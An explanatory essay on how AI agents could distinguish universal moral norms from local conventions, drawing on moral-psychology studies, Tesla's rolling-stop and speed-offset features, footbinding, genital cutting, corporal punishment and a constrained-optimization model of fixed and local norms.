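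In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that they had predicted only that people would judge distant wrongs less harshly, not that they would come to approve of them. (Colin Holbrook had also taken the other side, as a co-author of the 2009 defense of Turiel.) The share of participants who softened their judgment was more than four times the share who hardened it when an authority approved, nine times for acts long ago and eleven times for acts far away. They compared their short stories to rubber snakes, arguing that if one frightened a quarter of people everywhere, that would still be evidence of an evolved fear of snakes.

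Some of this imbalance may come from the scale. A participant who starts at "extremely bad" can only stay there or move toward approval, so even careless answers would shift toward approval more often than away from it. Piazza and Sousa's percentages also imply a smaller imbalance, about three to one, perhaps because they counted individual answers instead of people.

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, used a finer scale. They recruited people on the streets of Seoul and Los Angeles and analyzed the answers of 52 in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. Participants rated six acts, including theft from a stranger, spreading a false rumor and the unprovoked beating of a wife, from 1 (extremely bad) through 5 (neither good nor bad) to 9 (extremely good).

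| Average rating | Los Angeles | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Local leaders call it "not bad" | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| In a distant society | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| In the distant past | 2.31 | 2.64 |

All six changes from the first row are statistically significant. The largest, for the distant past in Seoul, is 0.63 points, about a fifth of the way from the original rating to the neutral point. In Los Angeles, the standard deviation rose from 0.68 to 1.15 when local leaders approved, so some participants must have changed their ratings much more than others.

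The effect of distance seems to be real but small for harms like these. For developers deciding which norms an agent should keep, it matters more whether people still think the act is wrong, and at all nine sites most did. This agreement does not extend to every harmful act. In the internet survey, people agreed much less about spanking and rough military training, where many thought the harm served a purpose.

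### What people count as harm

People who agree that unjustified harm is wrong can still disagree about what causes harm, which makes their agreement less useful to developers. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues found that people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar regarded rules about food and clothing, including one that forbade widows to eat fish, as universal moral obligations. Turiel replied, as Haidt and colleagues recount, that many people there believed that fish arouses a woman sexually, and that a widow who ate it would act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who saw only an odd rule about diet were judging a different act, and both groups might have agreed that a woman should not wrong her husband.

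Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, cite fieldwork that supports Turiel. Some Hindu priests believed that a man who eats chicken soon after his father's death keeps his father's soul from salvation. When the fieldworker asked priests to suppose that the deeds of the living do not affect the souls of the dead, those willing to do so tended to say that such acts were no longer wrong. Royzman and colleagues also report that in their earlier study, beliefs about harm predicted which students moralized spitting at the dinner table or incest between siblings, while disgust and other negative feelings did not.

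That result fits Haidt's, because his students also tended to condemn the acts they considered harmful. In the groups that condemned most of the offensive acts, feelings predicted moral judgments better than beliefs about harm did. A person's judgment of whether an act was wrong in any country matched whether she would be bothered to see it 70% of the time, and matched whether she thought it hurt anyone 56% of the time.

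People can also see victims that others would not count. In Haidt's interviews, some adults said cutting up the flag hurt the country, or even the flag itself. Others thought the broken promise hurt the dead mother's spirit.

Schein and Gray (2017), in *The theory of dyadic morality*, argue that moral judgment centers on such perceptions. They think people condemn an act largely to the extent that they perceive someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, and that this perception is intuitive and varies by degree. Judging an act immoral also tends to make people see a victim in it. Schein and Gray therefore reject the idea of harmless wrongs. In their view, people who condemn an act that others call harmless do see harm in it, and cultures differ morally partly because their members see harm in different acts.

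Haidt and colleagues likewise thought that condemnation can lead people to find harm, but they suspected that people sometimes invent harm to defend a judgment they have already made. One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitated before explaining that a piece of the flag might clog the drain.

One way to test the two interpretations is to remove the supposed harm and see whether the condemnation remains. The Hindu priests' condemnation tended to disappear. Haidt and colleagues mention an experiment in which people refused to drink juice that had contained a cockroach, even after the experimenters told them the insect was sterile. The germs they cited were evidently not their whole reason, although refusing a drink differs from condemning someone for drinking it. Probably some reported harms support a judgment and others only accompany it, and a list of answers would not show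 which are which.

If Schein and Gray are right, a developer cannot make the two-part rule precise by telling the agent to keep every norm that local people connect with harm. Almost any strongly held norm could qualify, including the widow's diet and the treatment of flags. A developer who leaves the diet off the list is relying on her own belief that a widow who eats fish doesn't injure her dead husband. She may have good reasons, but many people in Bhubaneswar in 1987 would have disagreed. By contrast, people who disagree about spirits can still agree that someone's leg is broken.

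### What an agent would learn by asking

None of these studies shows that a spanking becomes harmless when a school principal allows it, and the boy feels the same pain either way. If a harm-related norm should stay fixed because of what happens to the victim, that reason still applies even if 44% of people surveyed would make an exception. Developers might still want an agent to ask local people which norms are universal, and the studies give some idea of the answers it would get.

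In Porto Alegre, 60% of the maids, gardeners and other workers thought that eating the family's dead dog was wrong in any country, compared with 17% of the students, in whose homes they worked. A household robot there could therefore get opposite answers from people in the same home. It would keep the norm everywhere if it followed the workers, but treat it as a local custom if it followed the students.

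The question about authority has its own problems. Suppose an agent treats a norm as a convention whenever more than half of the people it asks would let an authority suspend it. With the internet survey's figures, it would adapt to local practice on abusing military trainees (58%) and on hitting (52%), but keep the norm against spanking pupils (44%). It is hard to defend this as the line between conventions and morality. The agent would also sort the acts differently if the answers shifted by a few percentage points, which the order of the questions might cause.

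Trust in an authority may also lead people to say that it could suspend a norm. If the delivery vehicle's makers asked local drivers, many might say that rolling through a stop sign would be OK with the traffic department's permission. They would reasonably assume that the department had checked that the crossing was safe, much as Piazza and Sousa's participants may have assumed that a leader had a reason for approving of violence. The drivers' answers would make the norm look like a convention even if they valued it only because it protects pedestrians. The makers would learn more by asking whether rolling through with permission would be OK even if just as many pedestrians got hurt.

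Even then, they would have to ask the pedestrians. Kelly and colleagues accepted only adults, as informed consent required, so they didn't ask any children of the age Ms. Williams taught whether it was acceptable for her to spank a student.

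## Practices that are accepted locally and do harm

The two-part rule gives an agent opposite instructions when a local convention injures somebody.

### When a third person pays

Suppose the delivery vehicle and one other car use a narrow street past a school. The speed limit is 30 kilometers per hour, but local drivers drive at 50. If the two cars travel at different speeds, the faster one tailgates or tries to overtake. Each cell below lists the payoffs to the delivery vehicle's owner, the other driver, and the children who cross the street, in that order.

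| | Other car at 30 | Other car at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle at 30** | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, −3 |
| **Vehicle at 50** | 0, 0, −3 | 3, 3, −6 |

Both drivers want to go the same speed, and they prefer 50 to 30 because it saves them time. The children are best off when both cars do 30, but they have no say in how fast anyone drives.

The three payoffs add up to 4 if both cars do 30 and to 0 if both do 50. But if the vehicle slows to 30 while the other car stays at 50, they add up to −3. With these numbers, a vehicle that keeps to the speed limit lowers the total unless the other driver slows down too.

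That result depends on how bad a mismatch is for the drivers. If each driver got 2 from a mismatch instead of 0, slowing down alone would bring the total to 1, which is better than joining in. Adding the payoffs also assumes that enough saved minutes can make up for an injured child, and many universalists would reject that assumption.

Other conventions injure nobody but favor one side. Suppose a driver and a cyclist meet at a gap with room for only one. If local custom lets drivers go first, the driver gets 3 and the cyclist gets 1. The opposite custom would reverse these payoffs, and each gets 0 if both go or both wait. The cyclist gives way because 1 is better than 0, so her compliance doesn't show that she finds the custom fair. An agent driving the car has less reason to break this kind of convention, since surprising the cyclist could hurt her. It can still give up its advantage by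 stopping well short of the gap, where she can see it is waiting.

How an agent should respond to a harmful practice also depends on its role. People may ask it to perform the practice, help someone else perform it, or give information about it. It may also come across the practice while doing something else and have to decide whether to stay silent or intervene.

### Tesla's rolling stops

A self-driving car can itself follow a harmful local practice, such as rolling through stop signs. In October 2020, the American carmaker Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to Full Self-Driving, a system that drives the car while a human supervises. The function let cars pass through all-way stops, where drivers from every direction must halt, at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometers) per hour.

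Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the conditions under which the car could go through an intersection without stopping completely. The owner had to switch the function on, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise the car came to a complete stop.

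Tesla's function copied the common illegal habit of entering all-way stops without halting, but the company had tried to remove the danger to pedestrians. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function through a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function, but acknowledged that failing to halt could make a collision more likely.

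A car that rolls through a stop only when its software detects nobody could still hit someone the software missed. Suppose, using invented rates, that a pedestrian is near the intersection at one stop in 50 and the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The car would then roll toward an undetected pedestrian once in every 500,000 stops. If each car made one such stop a day, this would happen about once in 1,400 years for a single car, but about every nine days across all 53,822 cars. Most of these pedestrians would probably get out of the way, but a risk that seems trivial to one driver may still matter to the maker of a fleet.

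Coming to a full stop takes a few seconds. The driver behind might not expect it, but the car can brake early and gently, and both cars are already slowing down. A full stop therefore seems well justified even in a town where hardly anyone makes one.

### Speeding with the traffic

Tesla has since given drivers in the United States a choice of driving styles. According to release notes quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), each more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. Within a day of the "Mad Max" profile's release, people posted videos of cars in that mode exceeding speed limits by more than 15 miles per hour and rolling through stop signs. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that NHTSA's response included a reminder that the human driver is responsible for obeying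 traffic law.

That same month, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations by FSD. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports from companies, and four media reports. The allegations include running red lights and entering opposing lanes. NHTSA does not claim that the software learned any of this from human drivers, and some of it looks more like error than imitation.

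Speeding in Europe is a clearer case of following local habits. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a supervised version of Tesla's FSD in April 2026. Claims Journal (2026) describes two of its functions: "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which allows speeds above the limit. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that regulators should reject both.

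Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's self-driving mode over about 400 kilometers in July 2026. The car broke the limit on 55% of the tested stretches in 30 km/h zones, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. On those stretches its speed averaged 44 km/h. The car also misinformed the driver, often displaying a limit of 50 after correctly detecting a 30 sign. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids that. The group did credit it with behaving cautiously and courteously around pedestrians. A three-day test by an advocacy group can't establish how the system usually drives.

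Tesla had published its own study that September. The company claimed that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match surrounding traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). One expert in Suryana and colleagues' study thought that matching the speed of traffic could be safer than obeying the limit.

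The best-known evidence for matching the speed of traffic comes from a 1964 study of rural highways by the American researcher David Solomon. Cars traveling near the average speed had the fewest crashes, and much slower and much faster cars had more. But many of the slow cars were turning or had just joined the road. When later researchers left such cars out, most of the extra risk of driving slowly disappeared.

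Craig Kloeden and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a 1997 study in Adelaide, Australia. In zones with a limit of 60 kilometers per hour, they compared 151 cars in crashes that sent someone to hospital with other cars traveling freely at the same places and times of day. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 kilometers per hour above 60. They found no significant increase in risk for slower cars.

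Physics also counts against matching in a street with pedestrians. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a one-second reaction and firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car doing 30 kilometers per hour stops in about 13 meters. If a child steps out at that distance, the car just misses her. A car doing 44 has hardly begun to brake and hits her at about 42. Software may react faster than a person, but even if both cars react in half a second, the faster one still hits a child at the slower one's stopping distance, at about 37.

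The argument for matching the speed of traffic is therefore most plausible on a fast road without pedestrians, where a much slower car can surprise people behind it. Even there, a vehicle can keep to the slow lane. In a 30 km/h zone, the evidence favors keeping to the limit, and the mismatch is probably less of a burden on drivers than the school-street table implies.

Tesla has moved partly in this direction. In November 2026, with RDW's approval, it cut the margin by which its cars can exceed European speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This lowers a car's maximum speed in a 30 km/h zone from 45 to 33 km/h. But if the car mistakes the limit for 50 km/h, it could still do 55. EU member states may vote on wider approval on December 15, 2026 (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

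According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, Tesla defends the speed offset on the grounds that the human driver remains in control. On that view, the car only assists a person who has decided to speed. This argument has some merit when the driver chooses the speed herself, but much less when the car picks one from the surrounding traffic and shows her the wrong limit. The danger to the child is the same in both cases.

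### Footbinding and genital cutting as conventions

Pedestrians do not benefit from the drivers' convention, but with other practices, the person harmed may also suffer if her family is the only one to stop.

For centuries, many Chinese families bent their young daughters' toes under the sole and bound them tightly, which broke bones and left many women barely able to walk. Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the cutter also closes most of the vaginal opening. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone some form of cutting.

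The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained both practices in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He thought they began in very unequal societies where powerful men had many wives and wanted to be sure their wives were faithful. Families competed to marry their daughters to such men, and the practices spread to poorer people. Eventually an unbound or uncut girl had little chance of a good marriage, so parents who hated the practice continued it for their daughters' sake.

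A simple calculation shows why no family could leave alone. Let h be the injury from the practice, m the loss to a girl who cannot marry, and x the share of suitors' families that insist on it. Parents who weigh only these things continue when

m × x > h.

If m is four times h, a family continues the practice whenever more than a quarter of suitors' families insist on it. If all families reason this way, a community is stable either when everyone follows the practice or when nobody does.

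Mackie thought that families could escape the practice by abandoning it together. From 1874 onward, reformers in China formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Because of the second promise, the daughters had potential husbands, which lowered x for members long before most people in China had changed their minds. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919, according to figures Mackie cites.

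He suggested the same approach for genital cutting. In 1997, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly declared an end to cutting after classes run by the charity Tostan. Thousands of communities later made similar declarations, though these don't prove that every family stopped.

Later research has challenged the marriage explanation of footbinding. Melissa Brown and colleagues (2012) analyzed data on more than 7,000 rural Chinese women and found no good evidence that bound feet helped them marry into richer families. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued that binding kept girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory-made textiles made this work less profitable. If they are right, many parents were profiting from their daughters' work, and a pledge about marriage would not have removed their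 reason for binding.

### The test in Sudan

Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt, Ernst Fehr and colleagues tested the convention theory of cutting in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm*, 2015). Families there usually had girls cut shortly before they started school, and marked the occasion by putting henna on the girls' feet. Parents might have lied if asked about an increasingly controversial practice, so the researchers looked for henna on girls entering school and estimated the share in each community who had recently been cut.

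Cutting rates varied widely across communities, with no clear gap in the middle, and families that cut their daughters lived alongside families that did not. If cutting were a coordination convention with the two stable states described above, most communities should have had rates near zero or near 100%. Efferson and colleagues concluded that families were not simply coordinating with their neighbors, and that programs that assume they are might fail.

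This is good evidence against the simple version of Mackie's theory, in which all families are alike, but families may still influence each other's choices. Suppose 30% of families in a village always cut their daughters, 30% never do, and the remaining 40% do whatever most families do. The village can then settle at either 30% or 70%. If the mix differs from village to village, a researcher comparing them will find many intermediate rates, even though many families are doing what most of their neighbors do.

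*The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) uses models to show that ordinary differences between people can keep a change in some families from spreading to others, even when people conform. Campaigns often recruit the families most willing to stop the harmful practice, but judging by these models, recruiting a representative group would probably be more reliable.

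Neighbors may also be the wrong comparison group. Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson (2017) used survey data from five West African countries and found that girls were more likely to be cut when cutting was more common in their ethnic group. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found in Senegal and the Gambia that pressure came less from future husbands than from other women, who saw cutting as a sign that a girl would respect her elders and deserved their support. An uncut girl could marry and still have no allies in her husband's household.

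The dispute affects how an agent could help. A mother in Gezira might ask a language model whether anyone will marry her daughter if the girl is not cut. If many of her neighbors have already stopped cutting, accurate local information could be enough to change her decision. If nearly everyone in her ethnic group still insists on it, the model could help her find other families who have doubts, since her daughter may do better if several families stop together. In either case, it would be wrong to assure her that the choice has no social consequences.

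### Nussbaum and Shweder on outside judgment

Philosophers and anthropologists disagree about whether outsiders should condemn female genital cutting. Martha Nussbaum, in an essay in *Sex and Social Justice* (1999), replied to critics who saw such condemnation as cultural imperialism. She pointed out that many African women campaign against the practice, so opposition doesn't come only from outsiders. She also rejected a comparison with American women who diet to meet a standard of beauty, because adults usually cut children by force, the result is irreversible, and it can permanently damage health and sexual function. Nussbaum agreed that Americans should criticize their own customs, but didn't think they had to finish doing so before criticizing anyone else's.

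Richard Shweder, whose research in Bhubaneswar had challenged Turiel, argued in *What About "Female Genital Mutilation"?* (2000) that campaigners against the practice exaggerated its medical dangers, citing a review by the anthropologist Carla Obermeyer. He also argued that they ignored women who valued it, such as Fuambai Ahmadu, an American-raised anthropologist who had chosen initiation in Sierra Leone as an adult. Shweder noted that many communities that cut girls also circumcise boys, and asked why Western critics tolerated male circumcision but found the cutting of girls barbaric.

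Better medical evidence came in 2006, when a World Health Organization study group reported on 28,393 women giving birth at 28 hospitals and clinics in six African countries. The risk that a baby would die around the time of birth was 15% higher for women with the mildest type of cutting studied than for uncut women, 32% higher for those with the next type and 55% higher for those with infibulation. The 15% difference could have been due to chance. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the women's age and education, but women who give birth in hospitals may not be typical.

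The findings weaken Shweder's medical argument for the more severe types. They don't answer his question about boys, and Nussbaum's objections about force and age also seem to apply to at least some circumcisions. Ahmadu's case differs from a seven-year-old's because an adult can consent to an operation on her own body.

An agent can refuse to help cut a child without settling the whole debate over female genital cutting. It should refuse to perform the operation, find a cutter or plan a trip abroad for the purpose. It can give accurate information to anyone, including someone who wants to understand why Ahmadu values her initiation. Shweder's criticism would apply more strongly to an assistant that lectured every Sierra Leonean user about mutilation, even those who hadn't asked, than to one that refused these requests.

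Genital cutting is a difficult case when a family will have the girl cut anyway. In 2010, the American Academy of Pediatrics suggested that American law might let doctors offer a small ritual nick, so that parents would not take their daughters abroad for something worse. After protests, it withdrew the statement within weeks. Opponents expected the nick to give the practice medical approval, and the World Health Organization opposes any cutting by health workers. A developer who knew that refusal would lead to infibulation would have a serious reason to consider the nick, but an agent will rarely know this, and parents could easily claim it.

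### Corporal punishment

Governments disagree more about hitting children than about cutting them. By 2025, nearly 70 countries, about a third of United Nations members, had banned all physical punishment of children, including by parents at home. Scotland's ban took effect in 2020 and Wales's in 2022, when parents in England could still plead "reasonable punishment" in court. Parents can legally spank their children in every American state, and more than a dozen states let schools do it.

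Public opinion of a practice can change a great deal. About half of Swedes approved of physically punishing children in 1965, and about one in ten did in 1994. Much of that decline came before the 1979 ban, so the law can't have caused all of it.

Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor (2016) combined studies of spanking that covered about 161,000 children. Children whose parents spanked them did significantly worse on 13 of 17 measures, including aggression and mental health. The average difference was about a third of a standard deviation. In 2025, Jorge Cuartas and colleagues combined 195 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries and found worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes and no significant benefit on the other three.

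The evidence linking physical punishment to later harm is mostly correlational, and badly behaved children may simply get spanked more. Robert Larzelere and colleagues (2018) argued that most of the apparent effect disappears when researchers properly account for children's earlier behavior. Anja Heilmann and colleagues (2021) reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time and concluded that physical punishment predicted more behavior problems later and did not predict improvement. It therefore remains uncertain whether an occasional mild smack does lasting damage, but it does hurt at the time, and there is little evidence that hitting works better than other discipline. In a small 1990 trial, briefly shutting children in a room worked about as well as spanking to get them to stay in time-out.

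Local acceptance may reduce the harm without removing it. Jennifer Lansford and colleagues (2005) interviewed 336 mothers and their children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. The link between physical discipline and children's aggression and anxiety was weaker in countries where such discipline was common. Perhaps a child whose friends all get smacked too is less likely to take it as rejection. But in all six countries, children whose mothers used more physical discipline were more aggressive and anxious.

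Hitting children also differs from footbinding because a parent can usually stop alone. Relatives may call a mother soft, but her son benefits even if other families continue. An agent can therefore encourage her to try something else without asking her to sacrifice his prospects.

A household robot should refuse to smack a child in any country, since it can use other methods and cannot reliably judge how much force is safe. A language model should refuse to help a father choose a belt to hit his child with. If he asks whether spanking works, it can describe the evidence, including Larzelere's doubts, and tell him the law where he lives. If a mother mentions a smack while asking how to get her son to sleep, the model could reasonably answer her question and suggest a calmer routine without commenting on the smack. Saying nothing about it would be much harder to defend if she added that he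 couldn't move his arm afterward.

### Refusing and intervening

Refusing to take part needs less justification than interfering, partly because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm. A father loses very little if his assistant mistakenly refuses to help him choose a belt to hit his child with, but if it mistakenly reports him to the authorities, the family may face an investigation or lose custody of the child.

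Suppose an assistant serves ten million families who don't abuse their children, and each year it wrongly concludes that one in a thousand of them does. If it reported every case it suspected, it would send investigators to 10,000 innocent families a year. When it was right, some families could react to the report by hurting the child more or taking away the phone she might have used to get help.

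An agent also needs to understand local institutions before it intervenes. A report to the police might bring a trained social worker in one town and, in another, an officer who drives the girl home and tells her father what she said. An agent should intervene only if it has strong evidence of serious and imminent harm, good reason to think its action will help, and no gentler option that would work as well.

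The victim's wishes can lower that bar. If a 14-year-old girl writes that her parents are taking her abroad next week to have her cut, she is asking for help against what others plan to do to her. The assistant should explain how to reach a child-protection service or an embassy, and warn her that her parents may be able to read the conversation. It need not treat helping her as interference with her culture, because she belongs to that culture too.

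Refusal can hurt the person it should protect. A woman whose daughter is bleeding after genital cutting needs to know how to apply pressure and where to find a doctor. An agent that refuses to discuss the subject would endanger the girl without preventing the cutting. A child who asks whether it is normal for her father to hit her needs an answer, and a father who admits to hitting his son and wants to stop needs help. Developers should make refusals depend on what the agent's help would do, not on whether a request mentions a harmful practice.

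Sometimes a refusal also changes what other people do. If there is no room to overtake on the street past the school and the delivery vehicle keeps to 30, the driver behind has to slow down too, which puts both of them in the cell of the table that is best for the children. The vehicle then sets the speed for everyone behind it, but it only stops them from breaking the speed limit outside a school.

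## How an agent could be built to tell the two kinds apart

A delivery vehicle might drive on the local side of the road but keep to 30 outside schools in every country. It would then be following one list of norms that vary by place and another that it keeps everywhere. Its developers can write both lists into the problem that the vehicle's program solves, but they still need a way to decide which list each norm belongs on.

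### The two-part rule as a formula

Engineers often describe an agent as earning as much reward as it can within certain limits. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its complete plan for what to do in each situation. The two-part rule then becomes:

maximize E[R(π)]

subject to E[Cᵢ(π)] ≤ dᵢ for every norm i in F

and E[Cⱼ(π)] ≤ dⱼ for every norm j in L(ℓ).

R is the reward the agent earns on its task in one run, such as the number of parcels it delivers, and E means the average over many runs. F is the list of fixed norms, and L(ℓ) is the list of norms the agent has learned in ℓ, the place where it is deployed. Each norm has a cost C, which measures how badly a run breaches it, and a limit d, the largest average cost the developers allow. For the norm about schools, C could be the number of meters driven above 30 and d could be zero.

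Call P_F the set of policies that stay within every fixed limit, and P_L(ℓ) the set that stay within every local limit. The agent has to choose from the policies that belong to both:

P_F ∩ P_L(ℓ).

All of these policies are in P_F wherever the agent is, so local norms can narrow the agent's options further but can't restore any that a fixed norm has removed.

Suppose the vehicle can keep left or right and can halt at stop signs or roll through them, which gives it four possible policies. Its only fixed norm is to halt, so P_F contains "left and halt" and "right and halt". In a town where people keep left and don't mind rolling stops, P_L(ℓ) contains "left and halt" and "left and roll". The only policy in both sets is "left and halt". Local tolerance of rolling stops makes P_L(ℓ) larger but doesn't change what the vehicle does.

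A fixed norm, such as the limit on risk at crossings, can still allow more in one place than another because the agent applies it to local facts. Developers therefore have to check that the agent has those facts right, as well as checking its norms. If the vehicle's estimate of how often people step into the road is too low, the vehicle will endanger them even though nobody has changed the norm.

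### Local restrictions that do harm

An agent can hurt people by refusing to act, so letting it learn any number of local norms is risky even though those norms can only restrict it. The car-rental assistant that learned its norms in Saudi Arabia in 2017 could turn every woman away without breaching its fixed list, if that list contained only prohibitions on injury, theft and similar acts. Similarly, an assistant might learn from a community that outsiders do not discuss family matters, and then have no help to offer a 14-year-old who writes that her parents are taking her abroad to have her cut.

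The fixed list therefore needs positive duties, which are norms that require the agent to do something. These are easy to get wrong. Suppose the developers require the rental assistant to serve women and men with a valid license at the same rate:

P(serve | licensed woman) = P(serve | licensed man).

An assistant that rents to nobody satisfies both this duty and the local restriction, which forbids renting to women. The developers could instead require the probability of renting to each group to be at least 0.95, but then no policy could satisfy both that requirement and the local restriction.

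Prohibitions alone rarely leave the permitted set empty, since a vehicle that stays in its garage injures nobody and breaks no traffic rule. A duty to deliver medicine would rule out that option. The permitted set can also become empty if local people object to what a fixed norm requires. If drivers honk at anyone who halts, the vehicle may learn that halting is a breach. Every policy in its local set then involves rolling through, which its fixed norms forbid, so no policy is in both sets.

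One solution is to give the fixed norms priority. Among the policies in P_F, the agent picks the one that breaches local norms least, by minimizing

Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, E[Cⱼ(π)] − dⱼ).

Here wⱼ is a weight for how much local norm j matters, and the second factor is the amount by which the policy exceeds that norm's limit. If several policies tie, the agent chooses the one with the highest reward. The vehicle would keep left and halt despite the honking, and the rental assistant would serve women.

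Priority doesn't remove every difficulty. A Saudi woman who drove away in a rented car in 2017 risked arrest, so renting to her could have exposed her to harm. The company might have done better to warn her and let her decide, or not to open a rental desk there. Fixed norms can also conflict with each other. If a vehicle's brakes fail and it can only swerve toward one pedestrian or another, P_F itself may be empty, so the developers need to have ranked the fixed norms too.

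### Three ways to sort norms

The formula is no help in filling the two lists. Developers could try to sort norms automatically in at least three ways:

1. Variation: adapt a norm if its content differs from place to place, and keep it if people everywhere follow the same version.
2. Authority: adapt a norm if people say that an authority could suspend it.
3. Harm: keep a norm if breaking it is likely to hurt someone.

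The table shows the results for four norms. The intended results follow from the arguments for matching conventions and for protecting victims, so a developer who thinks a mild smack does no harm would give spanking a different intended result.

| Norm | Intended result | Variation | Authority | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the left | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt | Keep (**error**) |
| Take off shoes indoors | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |
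| Do not spank a child | Keep | Adapt (**error**) | Keep, but only just | Keep |
| Do not assault a stranger | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Sorting norms by whether they vary between countries misclassifies spanking, because countries disagree about it, and classifies assault correctly only because nearly every country happens to forbid it.

Sorting by authority makes no clear error in the table, but its result for spanking could easily change. With the figures from Kelly and colleagues' internet survey, a majority rule only just keeps the norm against spanking, and it would probably adapt that norm in a country where more people approve of spanking. Even the result for assault depends on the wording, because the same rule would adapt the norm against "hitting".

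Sorting norms by whether breaking them causes harm would misclassify the rule about which side of the road to drive on. In a country where everyone drives on the left, a driver who keeps right will soon hit somebody, so the test would class driving on the left as a norm to keep everywhere. A developer who relied on that result would ship a vehicle that drove into oncoming traffic in countries where people drive on the right.

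The harm test can be repaired by comparing whole practices instead of single breaches. Let H(x, y) be the expected harm when the agent does x and everyone else does y. For driving,

H(left, left) = H(right, right) = 0, and H(left, right) = H(right, left) = c,

where c is the harm from a head-on collision. All the harm comes from the mismatch, so the agent should adapt. For spanking, H(spank, spank) is greater than H(don't spank, don't spank), because children get hurt in a society where everyone spanks and are spared in one where nobody does. The agent should then keep the less harmful version. With shoes, everyone can leave them on or everyone can take them off, and neither practice injures anybody. The repaired test gets all four rows right.

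It also needs much more information. A log of traffic in a town where everyone rolls through stop signs doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped, so the developers have to estimate that from physics or from data on other towns. They also have to decide whose injuries count, which was the problem with the widow's diet in Bhubaneswar.

Even developers who agree about the injuries may compare them differently. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people who care equally about harm can reach opposite conclusions. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, even if doing so would reduce the total harm.

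The repaired test sorts norms but doesn't determine what an agent should do when other people follow the worse norm. For example, it correctly classes footbinding as harmful but doesn't settle what a family should do if it would have to stop alone.

### Harms that every society accepts

Sorting by variation has a more basic flaw that better data can't fix. Suppose developers record whether each country permits or forbids a practice. If every country permits both a harmful practice and whistling in the street, the two have identical records. Any procedure that uses only these records must treat the two practices alike, so it either allows the harmful one or forbids whistling.

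Sweden became the first country to ban corporal punishment of children in 1979. A developer who compared national laws in 1978 would have found that every country let parents hit their children to some extent. The variation test would have classed that permission as universal, and an agent built on it would have treated smacking as acceptable everywhere.

Asking about authority wouldn't have helped much, because people who accept a practice have no reason to say that it would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. Records of individual opinions could reveal some dissent that doesn't show up in national laws. But those records often leave out the victims of a widely accepted practice, such as small children, who don't answer surveys. To notice this sort of harm, a developer has to look at what the practice does to people.

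An agent that follows the two-part rule needs two abilities, which Kierans and colleagues describe as separate problems. The first is predicting how a given population will answer a moral question. The second is reaching a judgment by validly applying the principles of a moral theory to the relevant features of the case. A system can do one well and the other badly. An agent could fill its local list by prediction, but it also needs some ability to apply principles so that it can recognize a breach of a fixed norm even when local people don't mind the breach.

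### Whether language models can tell moral norms from others

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined the internals of 14 fairly small models to find out whether they have mechanisms specific to moral judgment. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

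The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. In one etiquette pair, a guest either greets or avoids the host on arriving at a party. Other pairs involved prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence, and some described good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the raters mostly agreed.

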